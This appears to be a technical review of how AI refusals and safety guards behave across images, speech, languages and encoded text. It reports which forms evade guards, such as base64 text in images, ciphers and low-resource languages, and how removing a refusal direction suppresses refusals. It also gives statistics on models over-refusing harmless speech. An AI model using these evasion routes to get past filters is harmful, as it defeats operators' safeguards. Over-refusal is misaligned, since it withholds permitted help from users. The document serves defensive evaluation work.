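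The effect doesn't depend much on what the picture shows. A single ordinary photograph gave nearly the same shifts as the blank canvas (a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings). Extra length doesn't usually explain the effect either. Zhang and colleagues also tried neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image. In 11 of the 15 settings where they could make this comparison, the filler had a much smaller effect or the opposite one.

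In 19 of the settings, the image came after the request. These models compute a token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so the activations for the request were identical with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19, which means the image affected a later step. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the researchers measured the average change the image made at the last token of the input. Adding this change to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from the same requests with the image attached lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

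The reason some models become stricter and others looser is unknown. The image encoder alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 8B became stricter and the Thinking version looser. The training that developers do after joining the encoder to the language model seems a more likely cause.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that their results refute an earlier study of ten models, which concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. In all 22 settings, the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless text-only requests was larger than any change the blank image caused. The text still matters most, but a refusal rate measured on text alone can be wrong by up to 34 percentage points once someone attaches a picture.

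### The same requests, spoken

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models in English and Chinese. Each harmful request was presented in three forms: text, clear synthetic speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds. Three families of open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the requests, and speech made little difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% in clear speech, compared with 82.5% in English text. This part of the test had no harmless requests, so Gemini may be more cautious with speech in general. Deliberate attacks greatly lowered refusals in both text and speech.

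Other safeguards carried over less well from text to speech. Some requests contained a credential, such as an account number, and asked the model to repeat, format or save it. Wang and colleagues expected the model to leave it out. Gemini 3 Pro repeated the credential in 24% of cases in text and 78% in clear speech, while the open models' rates differed by only a few points. A user might reasonably want their own account number formatted, so this is weaker evidence of harm than an answer to a dangerous question, but it still shows that the same model can follow different rules in text and in speech.

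The open models varied most on fairness. In one task, the model was asked to choose between two equally qualified people who differed in a trait such as race or gender, and the fair answer was not to choose. On English questions about criminality, Kimi-Audio gave the fair answer 26% of the time in text and 74% in speech, while Qwen3-Omni's rate fell from 27% in text to 7% in speech.

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues found a larger loss of safety in speech. They gave 1,400 harmful prompts to two open models, once as text and once in a single synthetic voice, and counted only answers showing that the model had understood the prompt. They report that safety was about 31% worse in speech than in text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4-Multimodal.

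The 31% fall reported for Qwen2-Audio may be in outright refusals, which made up 46% of its answers to spoken prompts, rather than in all safe answers. It answered about 88% of the spoken prompts safely, whereas a 31% fall in safe answers would have left at most 69%. If so, some of the lost refusals became harmless replies. The safety labels are also uncertain, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 68% of those in a small check. Qwen2-Audio is older than the models that Wang and colleagues tested, which may also explain part of the difference between the studies.

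### Does refusal depend on the audio encoder or the language model?

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the part of a speech model on which refusals depend. They paired 588 harmful spoken prompts with harmless ones on the same subjects. For each prompt they compared the chance that the model's first word would open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with the chance that it would open an answer, such as "Sure":

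G = ln(p_refusal / p_answer)

They computed a direction from harmless to harmful prompts at several points in the model, removed it at one point at a time, and measured the change in G. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it at the projector lowered G by only 0.013. Removing it at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered G by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. A refusal opening had been roughly 900 times as likely as an answer opening, and became slightly less likely than one. In the other four models, removing the direction also had a much larger effect inside the language model than at the point where the audio entered it.

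A direction computed from written prompts had 99% of the effect on speech that the speech-based direction had. This suggests that the model's refusals depend on much the same signal for written and spoken requests, as one would expect if they came from text training. Foo and Lee caution that this doesn't show where the model computes its decision to refuse. The harmful and harmless prompts also differed in style, and the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79 when the researchers used more natural harmless prompts. Changing G doesn't always change the answer, since a similar change in DeSTA2.5, one of the models, turned none of the refusals into harmful answers.

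Lin and colleagues concluded that directions for increasing refusals must be computed from text, not speech. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless text prompts overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, but spoken prompts were separated at every layer. The team tried two directions computed from speech, and both made the model less safe. But one ran from harmful prompts to harmless ones, so adding it may just have made the model process harmful requests as harmless ones. The other ran from compliance to refusal, and its failure is harder to explain. Foo and Lee's speech-based directions did affect refusals, so speech activations can contain a usable signal, at least in the models they tested.

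The connection between encoder and language model can still affect how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on the same harmless questions, once as text and once as speech. They measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to harmful spoken prompts. The table shows the results for the smallest training set.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless text | After harmless speech |
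|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

Training on speech weakened refusals more in Audio Flamingo 3, while training on text weakened them more in Qwen2.5-Omni. Both are built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, so Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each connects audio to that model. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a narrow region far from text, so training on speech weakens refusals that the model learned from text. Qwen2.5-Omni passes speech through with little change and keeps it closer to text, so training on text affects refusals more directly. This explanation fits the results, but comparing two models can't rule out other causes, such as differences in how much safety training each had received.

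Roh and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harm but have stopped refusing. They point out that fine-tuning left the audio encoder unchanged, but this shows only that the language model received the same input as before. Better evidence comes from one of the two tests, where a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero. That would be hard to explain if the models could no longer recognise harmful requests.

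### When the risk is in the voice or the room

A child and an adult who ask how to use a power drill need different answers. Wang and colleagues built a set of spoken requests in which the words were harmless and only the sound suggested a risk. The speaker might be a child or have slurred speech, or a child might be audible in the background while someone asks for a description of a violent film. Before each request, they reminded the model that the voice and background sounds might matter.

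They also asked each model directly about the sound, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. This separates models that missed the cue from models that detected it but didn't act on it. In the table, "heard" is how often the model answered this question correctly, and "acted" is how often it mentioned the cue and gave a warning or declined.

| Model | Child speaking: heard / acted | Slurred speech: heard / acted | Child in background: heard / acted |
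|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1% / 0% | 72% / 1% | 43% / 2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 58% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 39% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90% / 1% | 61% / 13% | 92% / 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% / 40% | 93% / 76% | 85% / 43% |

Qwen3-Omni nearly always recognised a child's voice but almost never took it into account. Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately to 40% of the children's requests from the recording and to 85% when the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" beside the words. It could therefore have responded appropriately in most of the cases where it failed. Kimi-Audio didn't recognise that the speaker was a child at all.

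The scoring is strict, because a generally cautious answer gets no credit if it doesn't mention the child. Most of the voices were also synthetic, though using human recordings for some scenes changed the average scores by only about 3 percentage points.

The test also covers harm in the sound itself. Seven models judged whether recordings with sexual sounds in the background were suitable for uses such as teaching. They recognised 47% of the unsuitable recordings and wrongly rejected 9% of the suitable ones. A guard that processes only the words could not distinguish the suitable recordings from the unsuitable ones.

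Language can add to these problems. Gemini 3 Pro recognised private information, such as someone's health status, in 73% of spoken Chinese items. It still passed the information on in 68% of matching requests, compared with 22% in English. Wang and colleagues suspect that the developers did their safety training mostly in English, though the companies don't publish the details.

### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

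Background sound can also make a request less worrying. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful-sounding speech with sounds from harmless settings such as a sports match, a kitchen or a video game. In a sample checked by hand, people judged 92% of the utterances harmful when they heard only the speech, and 95% harmless when they also heard the background.

Twelve speech models refused between 18% and 66% of these harmless recordings. Every model's average refusal rate fell when Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background, so the models had evidently not made full use of the audio.

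A low refusal rate on harmless recordings is useful only if the model still refuses harmful speech. The paper's combined scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2-Audio each refused about 83% of the utterances without background sound. With background sound, Gemini still refused 66%, while Qwen2-Audio refused only 18%. GPT-Audio-Mini also refused few of the harmless recordings (20%), but it refused only about a quarter of the utterances without background sound, so its low false-alarm rate comes mostly from refusing little in general.

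Some of these refusals may be justified. Background sounds are weak evidence of a speaker's intentions, and a developer may not want a model's refusal of a dangerous question to depend on them. Refusals are more clearly mistaken when the words themselves are harmless. Lin and colleagues rewrote harmful questions as similar harmless ones, for example by changing a question about faking a bank statement into one about getting an official copy. Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of the harmful spoken questions and 22% of the harmless ones.

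### Transcribing first or judging the recording

An operator can transcribe speech and check the transcript with a text guard. Aloufi and colleagues call this a cascaded design when the language model also receives only the transcript. This design lets developers reuse their existing text guards and text safety tests. A transcriber may also produce standard spelling, which would avoid some of the trouble that guards have with romanised typing.

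But a plain transcript leaves out the speaker's age, tone of voice and accent, and any sounds in the room. A perfect transcript of the child's question about the drill would be identical to one of an adult asking the same question. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a perfect transcript would be the same with or without the background sound, so a filter that flagged the harmful-sounding version would also flag the harmless one.

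Transcribers also make mistakes, and these add to the guard's own. Suppose a request is recognisably harmful only if the transcriber gets three key words right, and it gets each word wrong with an independent probability w. The chance that all three survive is q = (1 − w)³. If the guard catches a share r₁ of harmful requests with correct transcripts and r₀ of those with damaged ones, its overall recall is

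R = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀

The table uses invented numbers.

| | English | Weakly covered language |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (w) | 5% | 30% |
| All three key words correct (q) | 86% | 34% |
| Recall on correct transcripts (r₁) | 80% | 50% |
| Recall on damaged transcripts (r₀) | 10% | 10% |
| Overall recall (R) | 70% | 24% |

The guard's recall differs by 30 points between the two languages when the transcripts are correct, and transcription errors widen the gap to 46 points. These errors can also cause false alarms, for example if the transcriber turns a harmless word into a dangerous one.

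Transcription quality can vary even within a language. Wang and colleagues used the transcriber Whisper to check their synthetic speech and discarded any clip whose transcript had more than 5% of its words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for different varieties of Chinese. Some of the errors may come from the synthetic voices rather than from Whisper. Discarding these clips made the test easier than real speech would be.

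A guard that judges the recording directly can avoid transcription errors and use sounds that a transcript leaves out. It still has to learn the language, and it may detect a cue without using it in its judgment. No published test seems to compare judging the recording with judging a transcript of the same recording.

A transcript can also include a description of the voice and background. Gemini 3 Pro recognised a child's voice 83% of the time and responded appropriately 85% of the time when the text mentioned the child. If those rates are independent, a system that labelled the voice and added the label to the transcript would respond appropriately to about 71% of children's requests, compared with 40% when given only the recording. This estimate doesn't count adults the system would mistake for children.

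## What closes the gaps, and for which inputs?

Training a guard on examples in a few varied languages improves its accuracy in many others, as long as its base model learned those languages in pretraining. Encodings are much harder to cover. A method intended to work across languages, ciphers, images and speech caught only 0.4% of harmful requests that appeared as encoded text in an image.

The table compares four remedies. "Held-out" forms are those absent from the safety training.

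| Remedy | Does it reach held-out forms? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then classify | No, it only adds the languages that the translator covers | Translating every message, plus the translator's errors |
| Train on more forms | Yes for many languages, with some evidence for altered text | Producing the examples, and sometimes more false alarms |
| Give a general model a written policy | It can apply new rules, but it adds no languages | Running a large, slow model |
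| Classify the guarded model's activations | Yes for many languages, partly for ciphers | Access to the model's internals, and a new classifier for each model |

### Translating into English first

An operator can translate every message into English and then run an English guard. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) provides a rough check of this approach. Bansal and Mishra tested their own multilingual guard, also called CREST, on IndicSafe, a collection of harmful and harmless South Asian prompts. The larger version of CREST had an F1 of 81.8 on the prompts in South Asian languages and 84.9 on English versions. WalledGuard, an English-only guard of about the same size, scored 88.1 on the English versions, and a larger PolyGuard model scored 91.4. Most of the benefit of translating here comes from using a stronger guard.

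The English text seems to come from the dataset itself, so a translator working on live messages might do worse. Translation can also remove the harmful meaning from a request. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about picking a lock. After translation into Hindi and back, it asks about opening the lock, and the label changes from unsafe to safe. The same question keeps its meaning when translated into French and back.

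Language models used as translators sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate. Bansal and Mishra used language models for some languages, but prompted them not to tone down the text.

Translating can still be worthwhile when it makes many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard catches 80% of harmful requests whose meaning survives translation and 10% of the rest. If a share q survives, the guard's recall is

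R = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q.

If a guard catches 50% of the requests in the original language, translating them first raises recall whenever q, the share that survive translation, is above 57%. When q is 90%, recall rises to 73%. Translation errors can also make harmless messages look harmful, so the operator would have to compare false alarms too.

A translator doesn't help with ciphers, which need a decoder like those used in normalisation. Translation may also lose local meanings. For example, a literal translation of the insult "banana" refers only to fruit.

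### From 13 languages to about 100

Bansal and Mishra built CREST on XLM-R, a small language model pretrained on 100 languages. To find a few training languages that could represent all the others, they translated the MultiJail prompts into each language, ran them through XLM-R and averaged the activations to get one point per language. A clustering algorithm sorted the points into eight groups. One group included Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala, and another included Arabic, Georgian and Pashto. They chose one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and translated 30,000 English safety examples into them.

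They then tested CREST in 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13, using machine translations of six English test collections. The larger version, with about half a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the other languages.

These averages make the transfer look better than it is. Four of the six collections contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The table separates those four from the two that also contain harmless prompts.

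| Language | Four harmful-only collections (average F1) | Aegis 2.0 (mixed) | JBB-Behaviors (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Galician | 88.7 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
| Slovenian | 89.8 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Javanese | 90.2 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Marathi | 89.5 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Icelandic | 85.9 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Hausa | 88.4 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Thai | 90.0 | 79.8 | 68.6 |

CREST did slightly better in Thai than in English on the harmful-only collections, but 5 points worse on Aegis 2.0 and 9 points worse on JBB-Behaviors. More false alarms in Thai would produce this pattern. If half of the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would score 67, almost as high as CREST's 68.6 in Thai.

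Galician and Slovenian, which use the Latin alphabet, lost less than 2 points on Aegis 2.0. Icelandic also uses it but lost 7 points. Bansal and Mishra attribute the larger loss to Icelandic's complex word forms, which the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

XLM-R was pretrained on all 11 languages, so CREST generalized to languages missing from its safety examples, but only to ones its base model already covered. Bansal and Mishra say CREST supports 100 languages but give individual scores for only some of them.

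A guard can classify a language better when it is trained on a different one. Bansal and Mishra trained guards on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each on 15 languages from the Indic group. The Hindi guard averaged 85.6, the Kannada guard 84.8 and the Sindhi guard 78.0. Even on Sindhi text, the Hindi guard scored slightly higher than the Sindhi guard (86.1 and 85.6). This could be because XLM-R handles Hindi better than Sindhi, or because the machine translation into Sindhi was poor.

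Transfer was usually better within a group than between groups. On Indic languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard led by less than a point. A guard trained on both languages had the highest average in each group, but it beat the guard trained on the group's own language only on collections containing just harmful prompts. It did worse on both collections that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so it may just have flagged more prompts of every kind.

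CREST also did well on prompts that mix several languages, although each of its training examples was in a single language. Its F1 of 92.5 on a harmful-only collection of such prompts implies that it caught about 86% of them, compared with about 62% for Llama Guard 3. It did much worse on questions about local cultural sensitivities, where the larger version caught only about 40% of the harmful ones and the smaller version about 53%. So a guard that handles a language well can still miss harms specific to the places where people speak it.

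### Adding local examples

Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia tried to add local knowledge to the training data. They began with 30,000 English examples. A language model picked out the quarter that depended on a particular culture, and a second model rewrote those for other countries. For instance, a question about a fake US Social Security card became one about a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document. Four models then labelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original label.

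The team translated the examples into eight languages and filtered out bad translations. One filter translated each example back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed. The final collection has about 387,000 examples in nine languages, including synthetic attempts to evade safeguards. The table shows how the guard's average F1 changed as the team added each part.

| Training data | Average F1 on multilingual tests |
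|---|---|
| English only (an earlier Nvidia guard with the same base model) | 64.2 |
| Translated examples | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| With synthetic evasion attempts as well | 83.1 |
| With quality filtering as well | 84.2 |

Translated examples accounted for most of the improvement, and cultural adaptation added about one point. Adaptation helped most on PolyGuard's machine-translated test prompts, where the score rose from 74.9 to 78.9. On the locally adapted prompts of RTP-LX, the score fell by half a point. The adapted examples may therefore have helped by making the training data more varied, rather than by training the guard to recognize local harms.

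The team also varied the number of training languages and tested each version in 17 languages. Averaged over four sets of scores, F1 was 74.6 with two training languages (English and Hindi) and 80.1 after adding Arabic and Japanese. With 6, 9 and 12 languages it stayed between 79.7 and 80.6.

These averages combine trained and held-out languages, but the held-out ones must have improved too, because Arabic and Japanese would each have had to gain about 47 points to produce the rise from 74.6 to 80.1 on their own. Training on a few varied languages therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, at least for the widely used languages in this test. The finished guard still did much worse in the African languages of the UbuntuGuard test than in English.

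### A reasoning guard trained on 1,000 examples

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, used much less data. They started with 1,000 English examples and a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained the model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning about whether a text was harmful. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts and for varied reasoning of about 512 tokens.

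Finally, the team translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. When the model judged an example correctly in one language and wrongly in another, the team trained it to prefer the successful reasoning for both versions.

The finished guard had a macro F1 of 84.3 in English on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, but only 73.6 in Bengali and 73.8 in Hindi. Its English scores were close to or above those of several larger guards. The final training step, which matched the reasoning across languages, hardly narrowed the gap between languages. It raised the Bengali and Hindi scores by less than a point each on ToxicChat and by about one point each on a second collection. The experiment doesn't show how the guard would do in a new language, because that step included every test language.

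Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning can widen the gap between languages. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 8B lost 5 points between English and Bengali, while GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard of the same size, lost 10. GuardReasoner was still more accurate in both languages.

### Transforming the training text

Translation is one of several ways to vary training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic trained on harmful and harmless requests and answers, which a language model wrote to match a set of written rules. Before training, the team translated and paraphrased these examples, made other changes that kept their meaning, and combined several changes in the same text.

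Detection generally rose as the team trained classifiers on more kinds of transformation. The team held the false-alarm rate fixed in this comparison, so the classifiers did not improve simply by flagging more. Larger classifiers also detected more, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on transformations absent from training. How well a classifier handles unfamiliar transformations may therefore depend on the strength of its base model as well as the variety of its training examples.

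The guarded system refused over 95% of 5,681 evasion attempts that used techniques absent from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This is some of the best evidence that training on varied forms of input can help classifiers handle forms they weren't trained on. But Sharma and colleagues don't report separate results for translated or encoded text. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own collection, so the test may not be fully independent of those thresholds.

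The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. False alarms rose more on chemistry questions. An earlier version, designed mainly to resist evasion, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later classifiers cover only chemical weapons. A general guard has to recognise many more kinds of harm, so it may need far more data to get the same benefit.

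### Giving a general model a written policy

When the rules change, a guard with fixed rules needs retraining, but one that reads a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, needs only the new policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well the models apply policies, but does not break those results down by language. In one test, the models applied several policies to each text, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was correct. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they are based on.

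The report's language test is a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, which the models took as chatbots. With the most reasoning, they scored as follows.

| Exam language | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85.3% | 81.9% |
| Hindi | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Bengali | 80.2% | 78.0% |
| Swahili | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Yoruba | 60.2% | 52.6% |

OpenAI notes that these scores don't directly measure how well the models classify text under a policy. The larger model did better on the exam in both Swahili and Yoruba, but scored far below the smaller one on UbuntuGuard when both the policies and the conversations were in African languages.

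Joshi and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as guards by giving them Nvidia's safety rules. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 77.6 on users' prompts in nine languages. CultureGuard, the same model trained on their examples, scored 85.2. Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.6 without that training, but it is about 50 times as large. CultureGuard had an advantage because its training and test examples followed the same labelling rules.

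A written policy makes it easy to add a new rule, such as a local definition of harm, but it doesn't teach the model a language. OpenAI also says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model checks. If one of those classifiers misses a request in Swahili, the stronger model never receives it.

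### Finding a layer that languages share

To build OMNIGUARD, the classifier that uses the guarded model's activations, Verma and colleagues looked for the layer where a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations, compared with unrelated sentences. They called their measure of this the U-Score.

Let eᵢ be an English sentence, lᵢ its translation into another language, and Emb the average of a text's activations at one layer. For N sentences,

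U-Score = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Emb(eᵢ), Emb(lᵢ)) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(Emb(eᵢ), Emb(lⱼ)).

The first term is the average similarity between sentences and their translations, and the second is the average similarity between sentences that don't match.

Suppose two English questions, one about a bike and one about a parcel, have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with their own Swahili translations, and 0.3 and 0.2 with each other's translations. The U-Score is the difference between the two averages, 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If all four similarities were 0.9, the U-Score would be zero, because the layer would not distinguish a translation from an unrelated sentence.

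Verma and colleagues calculated the score at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using general-purpose sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. They chose layer 57, where the average score across the natural languages was highest. This step needs no examples of harmful text. On four collections that contain both toxic and harmless text, a classifier using layer 57 was right 73.4% of the time. Accuracy was 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer.

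The team then translated 2,800 English safety examples into the other languages and ciphers. They trained the classifier on 37 of these 73 forms and held out the remaining 36 (24 natural languages and 12 ciphers).

### How much of the accuracy transfers?

OMNIGUARD's accuracy was 86.2% over the 53 natural languages and 73.1% over the 20 ciphers. The table compares it with other guards.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
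|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

PolyGuard was more accurate in high-resource languages, but OMNIGUARD's accuracy fell much less in low-resource ones. OMNIGUARD averaged 81.9% on the 36 held-out forms, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard that Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 37 training forms.

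These averages have the same weakness as CREST's. Five of the seven collections behind the held-out comparison contain only harmful prompts, and about half of the text in the other two is harmless. A guard that flagged everything would average about 86%. On the two mixed collections, OMNIGUARD scored 72.8% and 71.4% in the held-out forms, while the fine-tuned PolyGuard scored 74.1% and 72.3%. OMNIGUARD's advantage therefore comes entirely from the harmful-only collections. Its scores on mixed text are still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it can separate harmful from harmless text to some extent in held-out forms.

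The cipher results are harder to interpret. AegisGuard Defensive, an Nvidia guard trained on English, scored 10 points higher than OMNIGUARD on ciphers. It may flag most text it cannot decode, which would raise its score on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts.

The U-Score was far lower for ciphers than for natural languages, meaning that the activations for an encoded sentence had much less in common with those for its plain English version. The held-out ciphers were also a fairly easy test of transfer, because eight of the 12 differ from the training ciphers only in how many places they shift the alphabet.

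For each language, Verma and colleagues compared OMNIGUARD's accuracy with how well Llama could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. OMNIGUARD was generally more accurate in languages where Llama did better on the reviews. This pattern could be useful, because a model is less likely to give harmful help in a language it barely understands. But in some languages OMNIGUARD was fairly accurate even though Llama's answers about the reviews were near chance. Llama's activations may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, or OMNIGUARD may flag unfamiliar text more often.

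### Speech, images and encoded text in images

For images and speech, the team chose layers in two other models by comparing images with captions and recordings with transcripts. They then trained a separate classifier for each modality. The results therefore show that the method can work for images and speech, but not that a classifier trained on text works on them.

Average accuracy on speech was 93.1%. The classifier was trained on synthetic English speech, and most of the test recordings were also synthetic. The Jigsaw forum comments, which include harmless ones, are a harder test. Accuracy on the spoken comments was 82.0%, compared with 93.2% for OMNIGUARD on the same English comments as text.

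On images, OMNIGUARD caught an average of 88.3% of harmful requests across 11 collections. Ten of them averaged 97%, including pictures of harmful requests with the words rotated or mirrored. In the other, which contained pictures of requests in base64, it caught 0.4%. The classifier's training data was about 85% harmful, and these tests measured only how many harmful requests it caught, so its false-alarm rate on images is unknown.

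Verma and colleagues note that OMNIGUARD may fail if the underlying model doesn't understand the input. For encoded text in a picture, the model has to recognise each character and then decode the string. If Molmo 7B, the image model they used, couldn't do that, its activations would contain little about the harm, but it probably couldn't answer the request either. It would be more serious if the model decoded the text only while writing its answer. The score of 0.4% doesn't show which of these happened.

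A few examples can sometimes extend a classifier to a form missing from its training data. On requests rewritten as computer code, a classifier trained only on plain English was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples, it reached almost 100%. Part of that improvement may come from a shortcut, since the harmful items were instructions and the harmless ones were forum comments, which the classifier could tell apart without detecting harm. Like resetting a threshold with a few labelled examples, this works only after the developer knows about the new form.

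OMNIGUARD is fast because it reuses the guarded model's activations. In one test it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 410 seconds for PolyGuard. But the developer has to choose a layer and train a new classifier for each guarded model.

### Using every layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a classifier called SIREN that uses information from all of a model's layers. They trained a simple classifier on each layer and kept the activation values that contributed most to its output. They then passed these values to a small neural network, giving more weight to those from layers with more accurate classifiers.

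With Qwen3 4B as the underlying model, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.7 on seven safety datasets, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard 4B. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3. SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of the same seven datasets. It also did better on an eighth dataset that wasn't in its training, which contains reasoning written by other models.

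SIREN can also use a guard model's activations. When Jiao and colleagues applied it to Llama Guard 3 8B, the average rose from 77.0 to 87.1. The guard's activations evidently contained information about harm, at least as these collections define it, that its verdicts did not reflect.

Jiao and colleagues don't report results by language, encoding or modality. SIREN gives weight to layers that classify its training examples accurately, whether or not translations have similar activations there. The U-Score could help choose layers where they do, but nobody seems to have tested the two methods together.

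## What can an operator claim about inputs the filter was not tested on?

An operator can claim very little about a form of input that nobody has tested. If a filter flags few messages in Hausa, Hausa speakers may be sending few harmful ones, or the filter may be missing them. Good results in a related language are a reason to expect good accuracy in the untested one, but they don't measure it. EU law requires the largest platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. In the first standardised reports, only two of eight large social networks covered all of them.

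### What it means when a message passes

Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and a filter flags 2% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 95% in English and 45% in a poorly covered language. If π is the harmful share of traffic, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a message is harmful even though it passed is

P(harmful | passed) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The table gives the results for 10,000 messages.

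| | English (recall 95%) | Poorly covered language (recall 45%) | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages that pass | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless messages that pass | 9,702 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Harmful share of what passes | 0.05% | 0.56% | 1% |
| Messages flagged | 293 | 243 | 0 |

A message that passes the filter is about eleven times as likely to be harmful in the poorly covered language as in English. The filter cuts the harmful share of English messages to about a twentieth of what it was, but only cuts it roughly in half in the other language.

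An operator who watches only the number of flags could easily miss this. Most flags are false alarms in both languages, so the total falls only from 293 to 243. If the false-alarm rate in the poorly covered language were 2.5% instead of 2%, the totals would be the same.

A filter that flags nothing in some language should worry an operator. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag about 20 of every thousand harmless messages. If it flags none, it probably isn't processing that language as it processes English.

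The 1% harmful share is also an assumption. Operators often estimate this share from what their filters catch, which is unreliable where the filter catches little. If people with harmful aims switched to the poorly covered language and raised the share there to 5%, about 2.9% of the messages that passed the filter would be harmful.

### How many test items does a claim need?

If a filter misses a share m of harmful inputs, the chance that it catches all n independent test items is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, so a filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. After a perfect score on 300 items, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

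As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n items puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n. One miss in 300 items raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%. PolyGuard's test has 284 harmful replies per language, which is nearly enough to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%. The Nyanja part of UbuntuGuard had only 39 items. Even if all 39 had been harmful and a guard had caught every one, its miss rate could have been as high as 7%.

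The test items have to be independent, so ten rewordings of each of 30 requests don't count as 300 items. The result also applies only to the language and kind of test used. PolyGuard, for example, scored well on translated exchanges but not on Thai tweets.

An operator can also check live traffic. If someone who reads the language examines 530 randomly chosen messages that passed the filter and finds nothing harmful, the harmful share of what passes is probably below 0.56%, with the same 95% confidence. This requires a reader of the language and permission to look at users' messages, but no artificial test set.

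### Too many combinations, and averages that hide the worst

The number of test items grows quickly. The five forms in the table are standard spelling, informal spelling, one machine encoding, a picture of the text, and speech.

| What the operator wants to claim a 1% miss rate for | Harmful test items |
|---|---|
| One language in one form | 300 |
| 20 languages in one form | 6,000 |
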